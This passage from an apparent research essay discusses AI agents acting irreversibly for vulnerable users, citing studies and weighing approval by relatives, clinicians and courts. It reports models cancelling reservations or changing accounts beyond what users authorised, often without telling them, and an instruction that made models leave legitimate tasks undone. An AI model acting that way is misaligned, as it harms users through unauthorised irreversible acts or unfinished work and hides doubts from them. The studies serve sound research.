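| What the search showed | Older models acted in |
|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one existed | 80% of runs |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% |
| Both | 20% |

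Three of the newest Claude and GPT models, tested in October 2026, never acted when the search counted or listed a second reservation. But when nothing indicated a second one, they acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. A better model can only follow up clues that the search includes.

The researchers also told 13 of the older models that the action could be undone and gave them a tool for undoing it. Models that had previously held back now acted more often. That could be reasonable if they then told the user about the other match, since a user who doesn't know there was a second reservation has no reason to undo anything. But of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The newest models did not take this test and may do better.

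The same weakness affected longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave some customers of a simulated shop a namesake with the same postcode. When the lookup returned the namesake first, older models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without raising any doubt. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The best remedy was a lookup that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. It prevented all such errors, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But it worked because the simulated user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

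### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to decide how much of this to set by rule and how much to leave to the model. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Those phrases leave the model to judge which side effects matter and when a missing detail, such as which reservation to cancel for Sophia Silva's flight, is important enough to ask about.

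Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies even more openly on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which fits the point that an agent can close options by doing nothing. But it says firm rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. An irreversible act on behalf of someone who can't object seems to be such a case. A family could reasonably want a fixed rule that the agent never completes the sale of a house alone, even if its judgment is usually good.

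### A user who cannot object

Most of these safeguards assume a user like Lemkin. Owen may not understand a request for confirmation, and he may answer yes to a question and then no to the same one an hour later. He may not notice that a payment has gone to the wrong place. A thirty-day undo period does little to help him if he misses the message on the first day.

Zhao and colleagues describe three ways to deal with an assumption: checking the records, asking the person, and telling the person about the doubt. Only checking the records works without Owen's input. His answer may not settle anything, and telling him about a doubt gives him no real chance to object. The address check could also fail, because he might give the street where he lived as a boy.

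A user might also tell the agent things that are no longer true. In the reservation tasks, when the user added that there was only one match, older models became more likely to act on the one they could see, even though the search had counted two. Among models that reliably acted on a clear request, the rate of acting rose from 65 to 78 per cent. In other tasks, a false statement made the models more careful. For example, a user might ask to delete a folder and wrongly say it was empty when it contained one file. In tasks of this kind, the false statement reduced the rate from 67 to 28 per cent. The models seem to have checked what users said about the record in front of them, but often accepted what they said about anything else.

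A user's loss of capacity can therefore change an action's level even when the software stays the same. While Owen was well, he could restore a cancelled insurance policy himself within the cooling-off period. Now somebody else has to notice and act for him, which moves the cancellation towards R3. R2 has a similar problem because the user has to accept the substitute. An agent that keeps running after its user loses capacity needs a new set of levels. Owen's agent should send its notices to his daughter, and she should have the full undo period from the day she receives them.

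Accepting the buyer's offer would be reversible, because the sale would not be binding until contracts are exchanged. If Owen's daughter approves, the agent could therefore accept before the Friday deadline and leave the exchange for a separate decision. That would give her some weeks to find out what Owen wants. The buyer may pay for a survey and lose that money if she withdraws, so she should tell the buyer that the sale is uncertain.

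### How much authority people would give an AI

In the study by Sim and colleagues, the fifteen participants attended four workshops in Singapore, where they trained their AI agent, called ACPAgent, by telling it their values and their tolerance for pain and cost. They then said whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation in each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after answering.

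Participants said they agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). In nine of those cases they had just chosen the opposite, so the system had matched their own first answer in 56 (about 75 per cent). Some may have recognised the recommendation as a better expression of their values, as one woman did when she said the system gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Others may have deferred to a fluent explanation. One man complained that the system was too agreeable and never challenged him.

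Participants disagreed about how much authority the AI should have. One woman would trust it over relatives who "want you to live no matter what", and over a doctor, who she believed was legally required to attempt resuscitation. One man, who had agreed with it in four of the five scenarios, still thought a decision about life support was too painful for a machine to make. Another trusted only doctors. A widow knew that resuscitation seldom works but wanted it in most situations so that her children would know everyone had tried. A system that treated her answer as a wish to live as long as possible would have been wrong about her reason.

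Several participants wanted conditions on any such role. One woman's confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the system, and she wanted a human witness to the training. Another participant wanted to know who owned the system. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that would change with her as she aged, but she worried about letting it keep learning and still preferred the stability of a fixed legal document. That worry is especially serious once the person has lost capacity and can no longer correct what the system learns.

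Sim and colleagues think the most feasible role for AI over the next five to ten years is an advocate that presents the person's recorded wishes to relatives and doctors. Giving the system legal authority would require new law, and some participants had no one who could approve its decisions. The study can't show how people would feel about a real proxy, because it was small, most participants had a degree, and they used simplified scenarios in a single session.

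### Relatives, clinicians and courts

Asking for approval at every step would defeat the purpose of an agent. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary tasks attempted by an older Claude model. The rules would have stopped the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. Of its 770 successful tasks, 651 would have needed at least one approval. A daughter who gets thirty requests a week will probably start approving them without reading. She could set limits for routine bills in advance and look closely at the few requests that matter.

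A relative is the natural person to approve most of these. Owen's daughter knows him, can answer within the hour and will probably notice if something goes wrong. But relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, and under pressure they can go against wishes they know. One participant in ACPAgent recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the opposite. Owen's daughter may also have her own interests. A care home near her would spare her a long drive, and the price of the house matters to her if she expects to inherit.

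A clinician can say whether Owen has capacity for this decision, whether he is safe at home and whether his confusion might improve. Whoever approves the sale should have that information, but a clinician is not an expert on what a house means to him after forty years. The clinician's role is larger in a medical choice such as Ines's operation, but the surgeon who would operate is a poor choice as sole approver.

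A court has no stake in the result, can hear from someone who speaks for Owen as well as from his daughter, and can give reasons that others can challenge. It is also slow and expensive, and the judge may never have met him. Routine matters such as gas bills should not go to court. The case for using a court is strongest when the loss is permanent and the relatives disagree or stand to gain. The German law on early genital surgery already gives the family court a similar role.

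Whoever approves should form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. ACPAgent's participants, who were deciding about their own lives, did this and still changed their minds to agree with the system in nine of the 19 cases where it had disagreed with them. A tired relative who is deciding for someone else and sees the recommendation first may resist it even less.

### One default for many people

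None of these approvers would notice a problem that appears only when thousands of people use the same model. Suppose a town has 100 people like Owen and a home-care service that needs 30 clients to stay open. When families decide separately, 45 people stay at home. Then most families start using the same AI adviser, which gives safety slightly more weight than the families did, and only 20 stay. The service closes, and those 20 have to move as well. Each recommendation may have been defensible, and no single sale closed the service, but together they removed the option of staying at home for everyone in the town.

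A shared default also means that proxies make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people each have a proxy with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving up something irreplaceable. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 people lose out. If all the proxies rely on one rule that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody loses out and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. The average loss is the same, but if the shared rule is wrong, nobody is left who kept the option and could show the others what they had lost.

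Zhao and colleagues added an instruction telling models to act only on what the user's words had authorised. When the search counted a second record, the older models then acted 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. But for 16 of the 36 models, the instruction also stopped most action when there was only one record and nothing to ask about. A developer who added this instruction to a product would prevent many wrong cancellations but also leave many users' tasks undone, some past a deadline.

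A shared system does have one advantage, because a single correction protects everyone it has not yet harmed. But this only helps if the developer finds the fault before most people have taken the irreversible step. The developer could introduce a new default to a few families first, follow up on how they fared, and publish how often the system recommends selling a home or operating on a child. A court sees one family at a time and Owen's daughter sees only her own, so only the developer, or a regulator with access to its records, can notice that the same option is disappearing everywhere.
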